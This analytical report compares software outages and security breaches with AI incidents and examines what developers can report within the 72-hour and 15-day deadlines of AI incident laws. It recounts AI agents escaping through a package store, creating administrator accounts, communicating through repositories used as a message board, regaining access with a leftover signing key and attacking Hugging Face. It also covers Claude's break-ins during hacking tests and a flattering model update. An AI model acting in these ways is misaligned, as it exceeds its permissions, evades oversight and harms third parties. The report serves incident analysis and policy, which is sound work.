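CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024 it released a faulty configuration file that affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to a Microsoft count reported in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. In October 2025, customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lost access to the DynamoDB database service in Northern Virginia, which many other AWS services depend on. On 18 November 2025, most core traffic stopped flowing through Cloudflare, which carries traffic for other organisations' websites.

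The table counts every interval from the start of the failure.

| Outage | Source located | Main repair | Recovery | Cause published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Within 78 minutes | 78 minutes | About 99% of machines after 11 days | 1 day in outline, 18 days in full |
| AWS | 50 minutes | 2 hours 37 minutes | 14 hours 32 minutes | 1–2 days in outline, within 4 days in full |
| Cloudflare | Just over 2 hours | About 3 hours | Under 6 hours | Same day |

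The CrowdStrike times come from the company's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). A day after the crash, *Technical Details* (2024) attributed it to a logic error in one numbered file but added that the company was still working out how the flaw had arisen. *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) gave the full explanation on 6 August. One part of the software expected 21 inputs, but another supplied only 20. Every earlier test and release had used a wildcard for the 21st input, so the software never read it. The July file was the first to need a real value there, so the software read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

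AWS's fault was in the automation that maintains its DNS records, which tell computers where to find a service. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), two copies of the same program were applying updates at once. The slower copy overwrote a new record with an old one, and the faster copy then deleted the old one as out of date, leaving DynamoDB with no address. AWS had publicly named DNS as the cause by 21 October, as Nation Thailand's *AWS restores services after overnight DNS failure in US-EAST-1 region* (2025) shows. It had published its full account by 23 October, when Hacker News users were discussing it in the thread *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in US-East-1 Region* (2025).

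Repairing the address did not end the outage. A system that manages the servers AWS rents out had fallen so far behind that its tasks expired before it could finish them. Engineers had no established procedure for this and tried several remedies before they found one that worked. They located the original fault almost two hours before they restored DynamoDB, and about 14 hours before AWS declared the event over.

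Cloudflare (2025) traced its failure to a change in database permissions, which caused a query to return duplicate rows. Cloudflare used the query's output to build a file that it sends to all its machines. The file normally listed about 60 items, and the software that read it could handle at most 200. The duplicates pushed the file over that limit, and the software crashed.

### Why engineers traced these faults quickly

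All three companies had clear signs of failure, as websites returned error pages, computers crashed and connections failed. One of Cloudflare's automated tests detected the problem at 11:31 UTC. Cloudflare's timeline puts the first customer errors at 11:28, though the accompanying text gives 11:20 as the start. None of the companies had to decide whether a complaint was justified, as Anthropic did for weeks with Claude.

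The changes were also versioned. CrowdStrike knew which file it had released and when, so it could withdraw that file and state the 78-minute window in which machines could have received it. Cloudflare redistributed an older copy of its file. Restoring an earlier version is quick when the file is small and nothing else depends on the newer version.

CrowdStrike's error was repeatable too. An affected machine crashed the next time Windows sent the relevant kind of notification. The crash left a record of the computer's memory, where engineers could find the name of the faulty module and the exact instruction that had failed. When a language model gives bad medical advice, the transcript doesn't show which weights or training examples were responsible.

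Cloudflare's outage shows how much time engineers can lose when an error comes and goes. Its database was partway through a gradual update, and the file was bad only if the query ran on an updated part. Every five minutes Cloudflare might distribute a good file or a bad one, so the whole network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, particularly when the company's status page, which runs on unrelated systems, happened to go down too. Although the errors were obvious, they needed about two hours to become confident of the trigger. Claude's faults in 2025 were similarly intermittent but produced no error codes, which made them much harder to notice and to connect.

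AWS's fault depended on rare timing, so engineers could not easily have reproduced it. They still located its effect within an hour because the empty record stayed empty and anyone could look it up. A developer investigating an agent has the same advantage if the agent left behind a file or an account, but not if it left only a misleading answer to one user.

Even in ordinary software, rollback doesn't undo harm already done. Withdrawing CrowdStrike's file protected machines that had not yet received it, but staff and customers had to repair the crashed ones, at first by hand. Similarly, the pharmacy can restore its old prompt within minutes, but that doesn't help a patient who has already read the advice.

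These comparisons depend on when the count starts. CrowdStrike had shipped the mismatch in February 2024, and four releases had worked despite it. The full explanation took 18 days from when the fault began to have effects, but more than five months from when the mismatch shipped. Counting from the first effects is fairer, and the 22 days for Claude's compiler fault are counted the same way. Anthropic's full explanation therefore took only a few days longer than CrowdStrike's. Containment times differed far more, with the compiler fault taking 9 to 18 days and CrowdStrike's fault taking 78 minutes.

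CrowdStrike has since begun sending configuration files to successively larger groups of machines. Cloudflare has built a system called Snapstone that does the same, with live health checks and automatic rollback. AI developers can also release updates in stages, but this works only if they measure the right thing at each stage. OpenAI first tried its flattering GPT-4o update on a small group of users, but they liked it, so their response did not reveal the problem.

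### Why average repair times mislead

We can learn little about ordinary outages from three famous ones. The Verica Open Incident Database (VOID) collects public reports of software failures, and its 2021 edition drew on 1,803 reports from 598 organisations, according to ITOps Times. InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations* reports that, as far as outsiders could tell, organisations restored service within two hours in 53% of the incidents. Only about a quarter of the reports named a root cause or used a formal root cause analysis.

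By 2022 VOID's collection had grown to nearly 10,000 reports from close to 600 organisations (VOID, 2022). *The Verica Open Incident Database* reports that an incident's length was not correlated with its severity, and advises companies to stop using mean time to resolve (MTTR).

The problem is that most incidents are short and a few are extremely long. If nine incidents last an hour each and a tenth lasts 91 hours, the mean is 10 hours, which describes none of them, while the median is one hour. Incident durations often roughly follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. For such data

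mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms. If σ is 1.5, the mean is about three times the median.

Averages are also poor at detecting improvement. Nash's *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens* describes a simulation that shortened half of companies' real incident durations by 10% and compared the averages of the two halves. Incidents often appeared to have got longer, or to have shortened by much more than 10%. The result was close to 10% only for a company with thousands of incidents. Davidovič's report for Google, *Incident Metrics in SRE*, reached a similar conclusion by the same method.

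The formula for comparing two rates has a counterpart for averages. By that formula, with σ at 1.5, a company would need about 12,000 incidents before a change and 12,000 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction in the mean.

Some analysts would keep the durations and drop only the mean. jabenninghoff's *measuring incidents* agrees that the mean misleads but suggests using the median or the geometric mean (the average of the logarithms, converted back) instead. Comparing logarithms cuts the required number to about 3,200 in each group. But Nash also objects that the durations themselves are unreliable because people disagree about when an incident started and stopped, and changing the average can't fix that.

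AI developers have published far too few cases for either method. For the 12 product faults from 2024 to 2026 with known dates, the mean time from a fault's start to its published cause was about 30 days. Excluding one case, ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, lowers the mean to 19 days but the median only from 22 days to 21. The mean time to diagnose an AI failure therefore depends largely on whether the sample includes that case.

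### Failures in AI cloud services

Microsoft has the best data on failures in the services that run AI models. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined the company's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024. Its general analysis covered hundreds of thousands of incidents involving generative AI and an equal number from other cloud services. Its analysis of symptoms and causes covered a much smaller set of severe incidents, whose number was withheld.

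| Measure | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to mitigation, in undisclosed units | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Incidents that people reported, not monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms from monitors | 11.0% | 3.8% |

Engineers took 72% longer on average to mitigate the AI incidents. This figure compares averages, so a few very long incidents could account for much of the difference. But AI incidents also took longer within every type of repair and every level of severity, so the difference is probably real. It may partly reflect the immaturity of the AI services, 45.9% of which were still in development or preview.

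Chen and colleagues classed 14.5% of severe AI incidents as "invalid inference", in which the service returns a bad answer without reporting an error. Users often found these first. The rest were failed deployments and slow or unavailable services, much as in any cloud service. The causes were mostly familiar too, with infrastructure, configuration and code bugs accounting for 73%. Some of these could produce what users would call model misbehaviour, as when faulty graphics chips made a model write gibberish.

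Engineers often ended an incident without repairing its cause. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe AI incidents, but only 7.6% of repairs changed code. Engineers ended 15.2% of the incidents with a rollback, and 19.7% ended on their own. Mitigation time is therefore a poor measure of how long diagnosis took.

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers 156 severe incidents at Microsoft between April and June 2025. A quarter of the incidents in April took longer than about 32 hours from onset to mitigation, and a quarter of those in May took longer than about 49 hours. These figures are not directly comparable with VOID's two hours, because they describe the slow end of a set of severe incidents, while VOID's figure describes the middle of a mixed set.

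Automated monitors caught 74% of these 156 incidents. Servers also returned a standard error code in 74% of the incidents, and the most common faults were timeouts and exhausted hardware. Only about five of the 156 involved invalid output. This could mean that bad answers are rare, or that Microsoft's monitors were built to detect errors and seldom detect bad answers. Chen and colleagues' finding that many AI services still used monitors adapted from other kinds of software gives some support to the second explanation. Neither study measured how long engineers took to explain why a model had answered badly.

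### What breach figures measure

Security breaches are a better comparison for failures that nobody sees. Most of the figures people quote come from two annual reports, whose figures differ by a factor of more than ten.

The 2025 edition of *M-Trends*, a report by the Google-owned security company Mandiant, gives a median dwell time (the number of days between an intruder's entry and detection) of 11 days in its 2024 investigations. IBM's 2025 *Cost of a Data Breach Report*, which covers 600 organisations, gives a mean of 181 days to identify a breach and another 60 to contain it.

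The two figures are compatible. IBM's is a mean, so a few intrusions that lasted for years can raise it. The samples also differ. Mandiant counts cases its own investigators worked on, including many ransomware attacks, in which the attackers announce themselves to demand payment. IBM interviews organisations that lost data and asks how long they took. Both reports describe breaches from before the agent incidents of 2026.

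Who notices makes a large difference. In Mandiant's 2024 cases, 57% of organisations first learned of the intrusion from outside.

| Who raised the alarm | Median dwell time |
|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 10 days |
| An outside party, such as the police or a supplier | 26 days |
| The attacker, usually with a ransom note | 5 days |

The intrusions that outsiders report are the ones the victim's own monitoring missed, so they were probably harder to detect in the first place. The 16-day difference therefore doesn't show how much time better monitoring saves.

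Detection times for the agent incidents fall within this range. OpenAI took nine days after agents gained administrator access to discover that they had taken over its software store, which is close to Mandiant's median for internal detection. However, a monitor had raised an alert on the second day. Anthropic discovered its earliest known break-in about seven months after it happened, a little longer than IBM's mean.

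These comparisons are loose because dwell time measures how long the victim took to notice, and Anthropic was on the attacking side. Anthropic was also the outside party that alerted the organisations that had not noticed Claude's entry. The closest parallel would be the time an attacker's employer takes to learn what its staff have done, which no standard breach statistic measures.

Some of the work is also easier for an AI developer. A breached company usually has to reconstruct an intruder's actions from traces, and may never learn who it was. When the intruder is a developer's own model, the developer can have its transcripts and can switch it off. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it began reading transcripts, whereas the organisations in IBM's sample took an average of 60 days to contain a breach after finding it.

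### Which yardstick fits which failure

The published cases support comparing unnoticed agent activity with security breaches, and they support treating behaviour learned in training as having no close match in either security breaches or software outages. The comparison between serving faults and outages needs correcting.

ChatGPT's gibberish in February 2024 resembled a software outage. OpenAI contained it in about a day and published the cause within two, so it took longer to repair than the three outages but about as long to explain. The prompt change that made Grok talk about South Africa also resembled an outage, since xAI could date the edit and reverse it within hours.

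Claude's serving faults had causes as ordinary as Cloudflare's, but took between 3 and 30 days to contain. They took longer because Claude kept producing plausible answers, so Anthropic learned of the faults from users' complaints. A fault that outsiders notice first is more like a breach than an outage, whatever its cause. Outage times are therefore a reasonable comparison for a serving fault only if the fault produces errors that software can count.

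For incidents involving agents, breach figures are useful only for estimating how long it takes somebody to notice. They overestimate the time containment takes, for the reasons above, and they don't cover motive. Investigators of a human break-in can often assume that the intruder wanted money or information, but the reason OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face was still in dispute after five weeks.

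Behaviour learned in training can look like an outage at first, but its cause can be harder to identify. Within five days of releasing a GPT-4o update that flattered users, OpenAI rolled it back, as it would have done with faulty code. CrowdStrike could trace its outage to code that supplied 20 inputs where 21 were expected, while OpenAI could list only several training changes that might have combined to cause the flattery.

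VOID's researchers would fairly object that this exaggerates the difference. Nash argues in an InfoQ interview that complex software rarely fails for a single reason, and that investigators should look for contributing factors instead of a root cause. CrowdStrike's own analysis supports her argument by showing that the crash also required a missing safety check and a gap in the tests. But CrowdStrike's engineers could find each factor by reading code and confirm it with a quick test, whereas an AI developer may have to train the model again to confirm one factor in training. OpenAI took months to explain even the goblins, which had a cause as specific as a software bug.

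| Failure | Better yardstick | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Serving or prompt fault with obvious symptoms | Outage | A rollback may leave harm that has already happened |
| Serving fault that only lowers quality | Breach, for detection; outage, for repair | Engineers may be unable to reproduce the fault |
| Agent activity that nobody is watching | Breach, for detection | The developer holds the transcripts and can stop the agent |
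| Behaviour learned in training | Outage, for rollback only | Neither field has a figure for explaining it |

One incident can need several rows. Anthropic's break-ins combined a configuration error, months of undetected intrusion and recklessness that probably came partly from training.

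## Which report fields can be filled in at 72 hours and at 15 days

Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the first day of its review in July 2026, but another 48 days passed before it disclosed the fourth break-in. Other developers will probably also be able to fill in some fields of an incident report almost immediately, while other fields stay open long after the 72-hour and 15-day deadlines.

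The table below covers 14 fields that a full report might contain. It counts both deadlines from the day the developer becomes aware of the incident. It also assumes ordinary record-keeping, in which the developer logs the model version for each request and keeps conversations for about 30 days, but saves no copy of the environment an agent worked in. The marks have these meanings:

- "Known" means that the developer can usually give an answer that later evidence won't change.
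- "Range" means that it can usually give upper and lower limits or a short list of possibilities.
- "Unknown" means that it can usually give only a guess or a lower bound.

| Field | 72 hours | 15 days | Best evidence for the marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Known | Known | OpenAI identified both models in the Hugging Face break-in within a day of finding the link |
| Time of occurrence | Range | Range | Anthropic first dated its earliest break-in to April 2026, then to January |
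| Time of awareness | Known | Known | Judgement: the developer's own messages and alerts record it |
| Description | Known | Known | OpenAI's first account of what its agents did mostly held up |
| Observed harm | Range | Known | Hugging Face was still checking customer data on 16 July and described its findings on 27 July |
| Whether it continues | Unknown | Range | OpenAI found another running copy of its research model six days after reporting the family shut down |
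| Containment | Known | Known | Judgement: the steps are the developer's own actions |
| Extent | Unknown | Range | Judgement: people need days to read the suspicious conversations |
| Places affected | Range | Range | Judgement: customer records show where a deployer operates, but not where every user is |
| Reproduction | Unknown | Range | Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the Claude Code memory bug |
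| Responsible component | Unknown | Range | Developers published a cause within about five days of recognising the problem in five of nine product failures |
| Underlying cause | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI and Anthropic both revised their July explanations more than five weeks later |
| Similar past events | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic's first search missed a break-in |
| Repair | Unknown | Range | Agents got around OpenAI's repair of its software store the day after tests resumed |

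Nobody has measured how often developers fill in these fields correctly, so every mark involves some judgement. No dated case supports the rows labelled "Judgement".

### Fields the developer can answer from its own records

The model version is usually in the server logs. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model as involved in the break-in, and the later investigation found no others. The company had written "including", which was sensible because many agents shared one environment and other models might have been involved.

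The possible dates for the time of awareness are easy to look up, but choosing among them is harder. At OpenAI it could be any of four dates, from the first alert on 27 June to the discovery of the link to Hugging Face on 20 July. A report could list all four and state what staff knew on each, so that a regulator could decide which one started the legal deadline.

A description is reliable if it covers only what the system did. OpenAI's first notice correctly described agents escaping through a package store and using stolen credentials against Hugging Face. Its claim about motive, that "all evidence suggests" the agents were fixated on finding a solution to the test, proved less reliable.

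Responders can report containment steps exactly within hours because they know what they did. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used as a message board, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and shut down six groups of containers.

Unless it has switched off the whole product, a developer often can't confirm at 72 hours that those steps have worked, because agents may have left behind something that later agents can use to regain access. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in the software store and used it to make themselves administrators again. Deleting the earlier agents' accounts would not have stopped them. By 15 days the developer has usually had time to look for such leftovers and to rerun the task often enough to set an upper limit on the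 remaining failure rate.

### Fields that depend on other people's evidence

Observed harm means harm that somebody has already reported or confirmed. In the first days, the developer may know that a patient is in hospital but not whether the model's advice put her there. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face published its findings on customer data 11 days after its first notice. Hugging Face first described the files as answers to the test, and later said only that they appeared to be connected with it.

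Developers can usually give only a range for the time of occurrence. The range ends at the first known case. It may begin at the release of the faulty version, if the developer knows which version that was, or otherwise at the start of the surviving logs. Hugging Face also had to correct how long the attack lasted. The whole campaign took about four and a half days, but the agents were inside the company's systems for only about two and a half. Dubach points out that the duration determines which logs investigators need to search.

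Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report to the authorities of the member state where the incident occurred, so the location field affects where the report goes. A developer that sells through an API may know only the country of the customer it bills. It can mark that country "confirmed" and every other country where the product is available "possible".

The extent of an incident takes longer to establish because somebody has to read conversations. At 72 hours the developer can often count the exposed requests, but that count is only an upper limit on the number of bad answers. In the invented case, the three pharmacists need almost four working days to produce a range for that number, and they can't start until an engineer has built a classifier.

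### Fields that depend on experiments

To reproduce a failure, the developer first has to collect the full input, which may come from three companies. Rerunning a short chat then takes seconds, so computing time seldom delays reproduction. By day 15, the developer can usually report how many reruns failed out of the total, or an upper limit on the failure rate if none did. It is more likely to miss this deadline for long agent runs.

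The evidence on whether developers can identify the responsible component by these deadlines is more evenly balanced than the marks suggest. Of the nine product failures with published dates, developers explained at least three within 72 hours of recognising the problem and five within 15 days. But the quick cases had obvious symptoms, and published cases are a biased sample, so a short list of suspected components is more realistic at 15 days than a single confirmed one.

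The underlying cause is the hardest field to complete, partly because nobody has settled what counts as a complete answer. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that a draft of the EU's code of practice required a root cause analysis without describing how to conduct one or what evidence to base it on. A developer could reasonably name the faulty release, the training reward behind it or the decision to skip a test as the cause.

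In the field for similar past events, a developer can report only what it has found and where it looked. On 28 July OpenAI wrote that it had not identified any other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face break-in. That may well have been accurate, but readers learned only on 5 August that agents had compromised OpenAI's own software store before the break-in. The outside investigators could not establish whether similar events had happened earlier. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July.

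A repair, unlike containment, is meant to let the system run again safely. At 15 days, a developer can often describe a repair and report how many test runs it has passed. But if the cause is still unknown, the developer can't be confident that the tests cover the right conditions.

### Incidents that change the marks

The table describes a typical incident, and some kinds of incident shift several fields at once.

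| Kind of incident | How the marks change | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A logged change to a prompt | Component becomes known at 72 hours | xAI explained Grok's remarks on South Africa in under 43 hours |
| A software fault with obvious symptoms | Component becomes known at 72 hours | OpenAI explained ChatGPT's gibberish in one to two days |
| An intermittent fault behind plausible answers | Reproduction and component stay unknown at 15 days | Anthropic needed weeks to explain Claude's faults in 2025 |
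| Behaviour learned in training | The faulty release becomes known at 72 hours, but the cause may stay unknown for months | OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o within days; it took months to explain the goblins |
| Agents that nobody was watching | Extent and places stay unknown at 15 days | OpenAI was still notifying organisations in the autumn |
| A model that people download and run themselves | Extent and places may stay unknown permanently | Judgement: nobody holds a complete list of users |

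Even a prompt change can leave part of the explanation open, since xAI never said who had edited Grok's prompt or why.

Two companies can also establish different facts about the same incident. AFME's *Consultation Response Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act- Incident Reporting* (2025), by a trade association for banks and other financial firms, gives the example of a recruitment system built on another company's general-purpose model. An update to the model introduces a bias, and the system starts rejecting candidates from one group. The recruitment company could identify the update as the source within hours by comparing dates and switching versions, if the old version is still available. It could not explain the bias, because the training records belong to the model's developer.

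### What preparation could remove

The obstacles differ among the ten fields that are not known at both deadlines. The division below is a judgement, because no developer has published a comparison of similar incidents with and without preparation.

| Field | Obstacles that preparation could remove | Obstacles that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Time of occurrence | Logs deleted before anyone knows of the incident | Early cases that no search recognises |
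| Observed harm | No way to contact affected users | Injuries that appear late or that nobody reports |
| Whether it continues | No list of running copies of the model | Failures too rare for reruns to exclude |
| Extent | No version label on each request; no labelled conversations for testing a classifier | Bad answers that look like good ones |
| Places affected | No country or emergency contact for each customer | Users of downloaded models |
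| Reproduction | Missing inputs, old versions and copies of the environment | Behaviour that appears once in many thousands of runs |
| Responsible component | Several changes released together | Failures that need a rare combination of conditions |
| Underlying cause | No saved checkpoints from training | Weeks or months of retraining, perhaps without an answer |
| Similar past events | Earlier alerts scattered among teams; no network logs | Events that left no record |
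| Repair | No tested way to roll back | Causes that nobody has found |

Some of the most useful preparations are inexpensive. Dubach recommends using a single clock to timestamp model actions, tool calls, logins and network traffic, and giving the person in charge of an incident a tested way to contact outside victims. OpenAI did not have a time for each action, and it apparently had no direct way to contact the right people at Hugging Face.

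During its investigation, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attacker's log with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, and now advises others to choose and test such a model before they need one. A developer could more easily arrange an exception to the safeguards for its own investigators, but blocked requests could delay a deployer or a victim by a day.

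Preparation helps less with finding the underlying cause. A developer with every transcript and checkpoint could start its training experiments sooner, but would still have to run them.

### Two specimen reports for the pharmacy

The reports below concern the invented medication assistant. Day 0 is the day the hospital doctor called the pharmacy. The developer received the transcript on day 5, so its 72 hours end on day 8 and its 15 days on day 20. The labels in brackets come from Dubach, who sorts claims into confirmed (named evidence supports the claim), assessed (a named source interprets the evidence), unknown and corrected.

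The first report, on day 8, might read:

> On day −1 a pharmacy's medication assistant, which runs on the developer's current model version, told a patient to double a missed dose (confirmed). This is the first known case, but earlier ones are possible. The hospital that admitted the patient considers the extra dose the probable cause (assessed). The developer became aware on day 5. The pharmacy has blocked questions about missed doses since day 0, and the developer suspended log deletion on day 5 (confirmed). Whether other services that use this model give the same advice is unknown. The assistant held 200,000 conversations in the ten days before day 0, about 12,500 of them about missed doses. How many included bad advice is unknown. The pharmacy operates in one country, but some patients may have used the assistant abroad. The developer has not tried to reproduce the answer, because it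 does not yet have the drug database's original response. It suspects three recent changes: the model version, the system prompt and the database's response format. It has tested none of them, and the fault may be older than all three. It has not yet searched for similar past events or designed a repair.

The second report, on day 20, might read:

> The earliest bad answer found so far dates from day −6, not day −1 (corrected). A search of 15 days of logs from before the three changes found no earlier case, and older logs no longer exist. Pharmacists read all 2,400 conversations that a classifier had flagged and 3,000 others chosen at random, and found 407 with the bad advice (confirmed). The likely total is 420 to 880, at 95% confidence (assessed). The pharmacy has reached the patients in 340 of the 407 conversations. Fifty-two had taken the extra dose, and only the original patient needed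 hospital treatment (confirmed). Harm to the remaining patients is unknown. The assistant gave the bad advice in 40 of 1,000 reruns of the original conversation, a failure rate of 3% to 5.4% at 95% confidence. Restoring either the old prompt or the old database format reduced this to 0 in 1,000, a rate below about 0.3%, so the failure in this conversation requires both changes (confirmed). The old model version failed in 10 of 1,000 runs, and the developer does not know why the new version fails more often. The scaffolding now passes on the database's missed-dose advice, and the pharmacy has restored the instruction it had deleted from the prompt. The repaired assistant answered 300 randomly chosen missed-dose questions safely, so its remaining failure rate is probably below 1% (assessed). The developer has not searched other customers' conversations, some of which it does not store.

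The developer was able to test the suspected causes because the pharmacy and the database supplier provided their old versions, which let it restore one component at a time. It was able to estimate a range for the count because people read a sample of the conversations that the classifier had not flagged. Between 13 and 473 conversations probably contain bad advice that nobody has found, and the pharmacy can't telephone those patients.

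Guessing at the cause on day 8 could have done harm. If the developer had blamed its new model version and rolled it back, the failure rate would have fallen from 4% to 1%, which might have looked like success in a small test. The pharmacy might then have let the assistant answer missed-dose questions again, with one patient in a hundred still getting dangerous advice.

Other pharmacies could have acted on the first report despite its gaps. Knowing which model was involved and what it had told the patient would have been enough for them to block the same questions while they checked their own assistants.

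### The dispute over early deadlines

Critics of early deadlines mostly object to the work they create and the uncertainty about what to report. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that New York's RAISE bill was "overly broad/unclear in some of its key definitions". Clark also warned that a 72-hour deadline could lead to unnecessary reports that distract companies from serious problems. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open-source AI, called the deadline infeasible for developers that release their weights, because the bill would have made them monitor what other people did with the model. CalChamber, California's chamber of commerce, found the reporting rules in an earlier California bill, SB 1047, unreasonable and vague.

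In its response to the European Commission, AFME wants companies to have to inform the authorities before altering a system only if the action may "significantly affect" an investigation, because responders routinely update software, replace hardware and change configurations to contain an incident. It also wants companies to report each incident once, instead of filing separate reports under AI, data protection and financial rules.

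Defenders put more weight on speed. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, sponsors Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores present the 72-hour deadline, instead of 15 days, as an added protection. Bores replied to Clark that financial companies already report cyber incidents within 72 hours and that the first report need only be short. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* lists early detection and quick action among the aims of Article 73. A California State Assembly committee also wanted severe incidents to be tracked and addressed promptly, although the state settled on 15 days.

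US Rep. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require an initial report and supplements as more information became available, according to his office. It would also encourage companies to file early in good faith. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes another federal bill, FRONTIER, which would set a 72-hour deadline where an earlier proposal had 15 days. The post's author thinks the shorter deadline was probably a good decision after the events of July 2026.

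The July disclosures are a useful test of both positions, although they were public statements and not the confidential reports that the laws require.

### Wrong causes and defensive wording

Companies risk publishing wrong explanations, as all three did. Hugging Face was wrong about the kind of model behind the attack, and OpenAI and Anthropic were at least partly wrong about why their models had attacked.

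A 15-day deadline would have prevented only the first of these errors, because Hugging Face learned the truth within days, while OpenAI revised its explanation after 36 days and Anthropic after 41. Even with 15 days to investigate, both would probably have reported the same mistaken motive. A better safeguard is to leave the cause blank until somebody has tested it, which California and New York already allow.

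Dubach argues that changes to a public account are not a failure of reporting if the company dates and explains them. OpenAI added dated updates above its original notice on 28 and 29 July, and Anthropic wrote that its post reflected its "current understanding". These practices let readers see what had changed, but neither company said how confident it was in its claims about motive.

The evidence that deadlines cause defensive wording is weaker. OpenAI's first notice did not mention the compromise of its own software store, and Hugging Face's first notice described access to "a limited set of internal datasets". Hugging Face later reported that the agents had also reached an internal database and a secret file containing 136 keys. Dubach notes that the agents had also obtained write permissions, although the company found that no altered software had reached its users. Both notices were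 reassuring, but there is no proof that either company was responding to a legal deadline.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) points out that New York can fine a developer for inaccurate information as well as for failing to report. A company's lawyers might therefore prefer "unknown" to an honest estimate that could later prove wrong. Regulators could reduce this incentive by stating that they won't penalise an estimate if the developer labels it as one and gives its basis.

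### Work taken from containment

Nobody has shown that writing reports delayed containment in July 2026. OpenAI published its first notice while it was still finding and shutting down copies of its research model, but that doesn't show that one task slowed the other. The amount of work also depends on the length of the report. OpenAI's full account ran to 37 pages and the outside investigators' to 91, according to Fortune, whereas a first report in New York needs only four short answers. Several overlapping regimes would add more work, so AFME's proposal to report once is sensible. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes New York's law as "another unique state standard".

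AFME's objection to the rule on altering systems is partly right. OpenAI's responders had to remove administrator accounts and rebuild machines immediately, and any of those actions could have destroyed evidence. They should not have had to wait for a regulator, but Article 73 would only have required them to notify one. AFME's wording would let the company decide which changes are significant before it knows the cause. Copying a machine's storage before rebuilding it would usually protect the evidence better than either rule.

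AFME also asks why the draft gives deployers only 24 hours to tell the provider about a serious incident when the provider has 15 days to report it. The shorter deadline makes sense because a developer can't start its part of the diagnosis until the deployer tells it what happened. The pharmacy found the transcript on day 2 but did not send it until day 5, and the delay improved neither company's report.

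### Early warnings and repeated failures

The July cases are strong evidence that a company can issue a useful warning before it knows what caused an incident. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens before it knew whose model had attacked it. On 6 July, one day after finding the compromise, OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw that had given agents control of the software store. JFrog could work on a fix without knowing why the agents had sought that control.

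The clearest benefit came from OpenAI's notice of 21 July, which prompted the review in which Anthropic found its own three break-ins. If OpenAI had waited until 4 August, the end of a 15-day period, Anthropic might have started that review two weeks later. But this benefit depended on the notice being public, because a confidential report to a state office would not have reached Anthropic unless officials had passed on a warning. Article 73 is somewhat stronger on this point. It requires national authorities to take appropriate measures within seven days of a report and notify the Commission immediately, though it doesn't specifically require them to warn other developers.

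Outsiders may also be able to alert a regulator before the developer does. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* quotes a provision that opens New York's reporting system to the public as well as developers. A victim such as Hugging Face could use it to describe an attack without knowing who was responsible.

Delay can also hide a series of failures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The dates show how much difference a deadline might have made:

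| Warning | Report due after 72 hours | Report due after 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Alert of 27 June | 30 June, 11 days before the break-in | 12 July, during the break-in |
| Compromised store found on 5 July | 8 July, 3 days before the break-in | 20 July, a week after the break-in ended |

An early report might have helped even if no regulator had responded. To write one on 30 June, OpenAI would have had to record how its agents were using the store, including the message board that its leaders still didn't know about on 5 July.

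But neither warning would clearly have triggered a duty to report, because the agents had not yet injured anyone or attacked Hugging Face. The FRONTIER bill would address this gap more directly than a shorter deadline alone, since three of its four triggers don't require harm.
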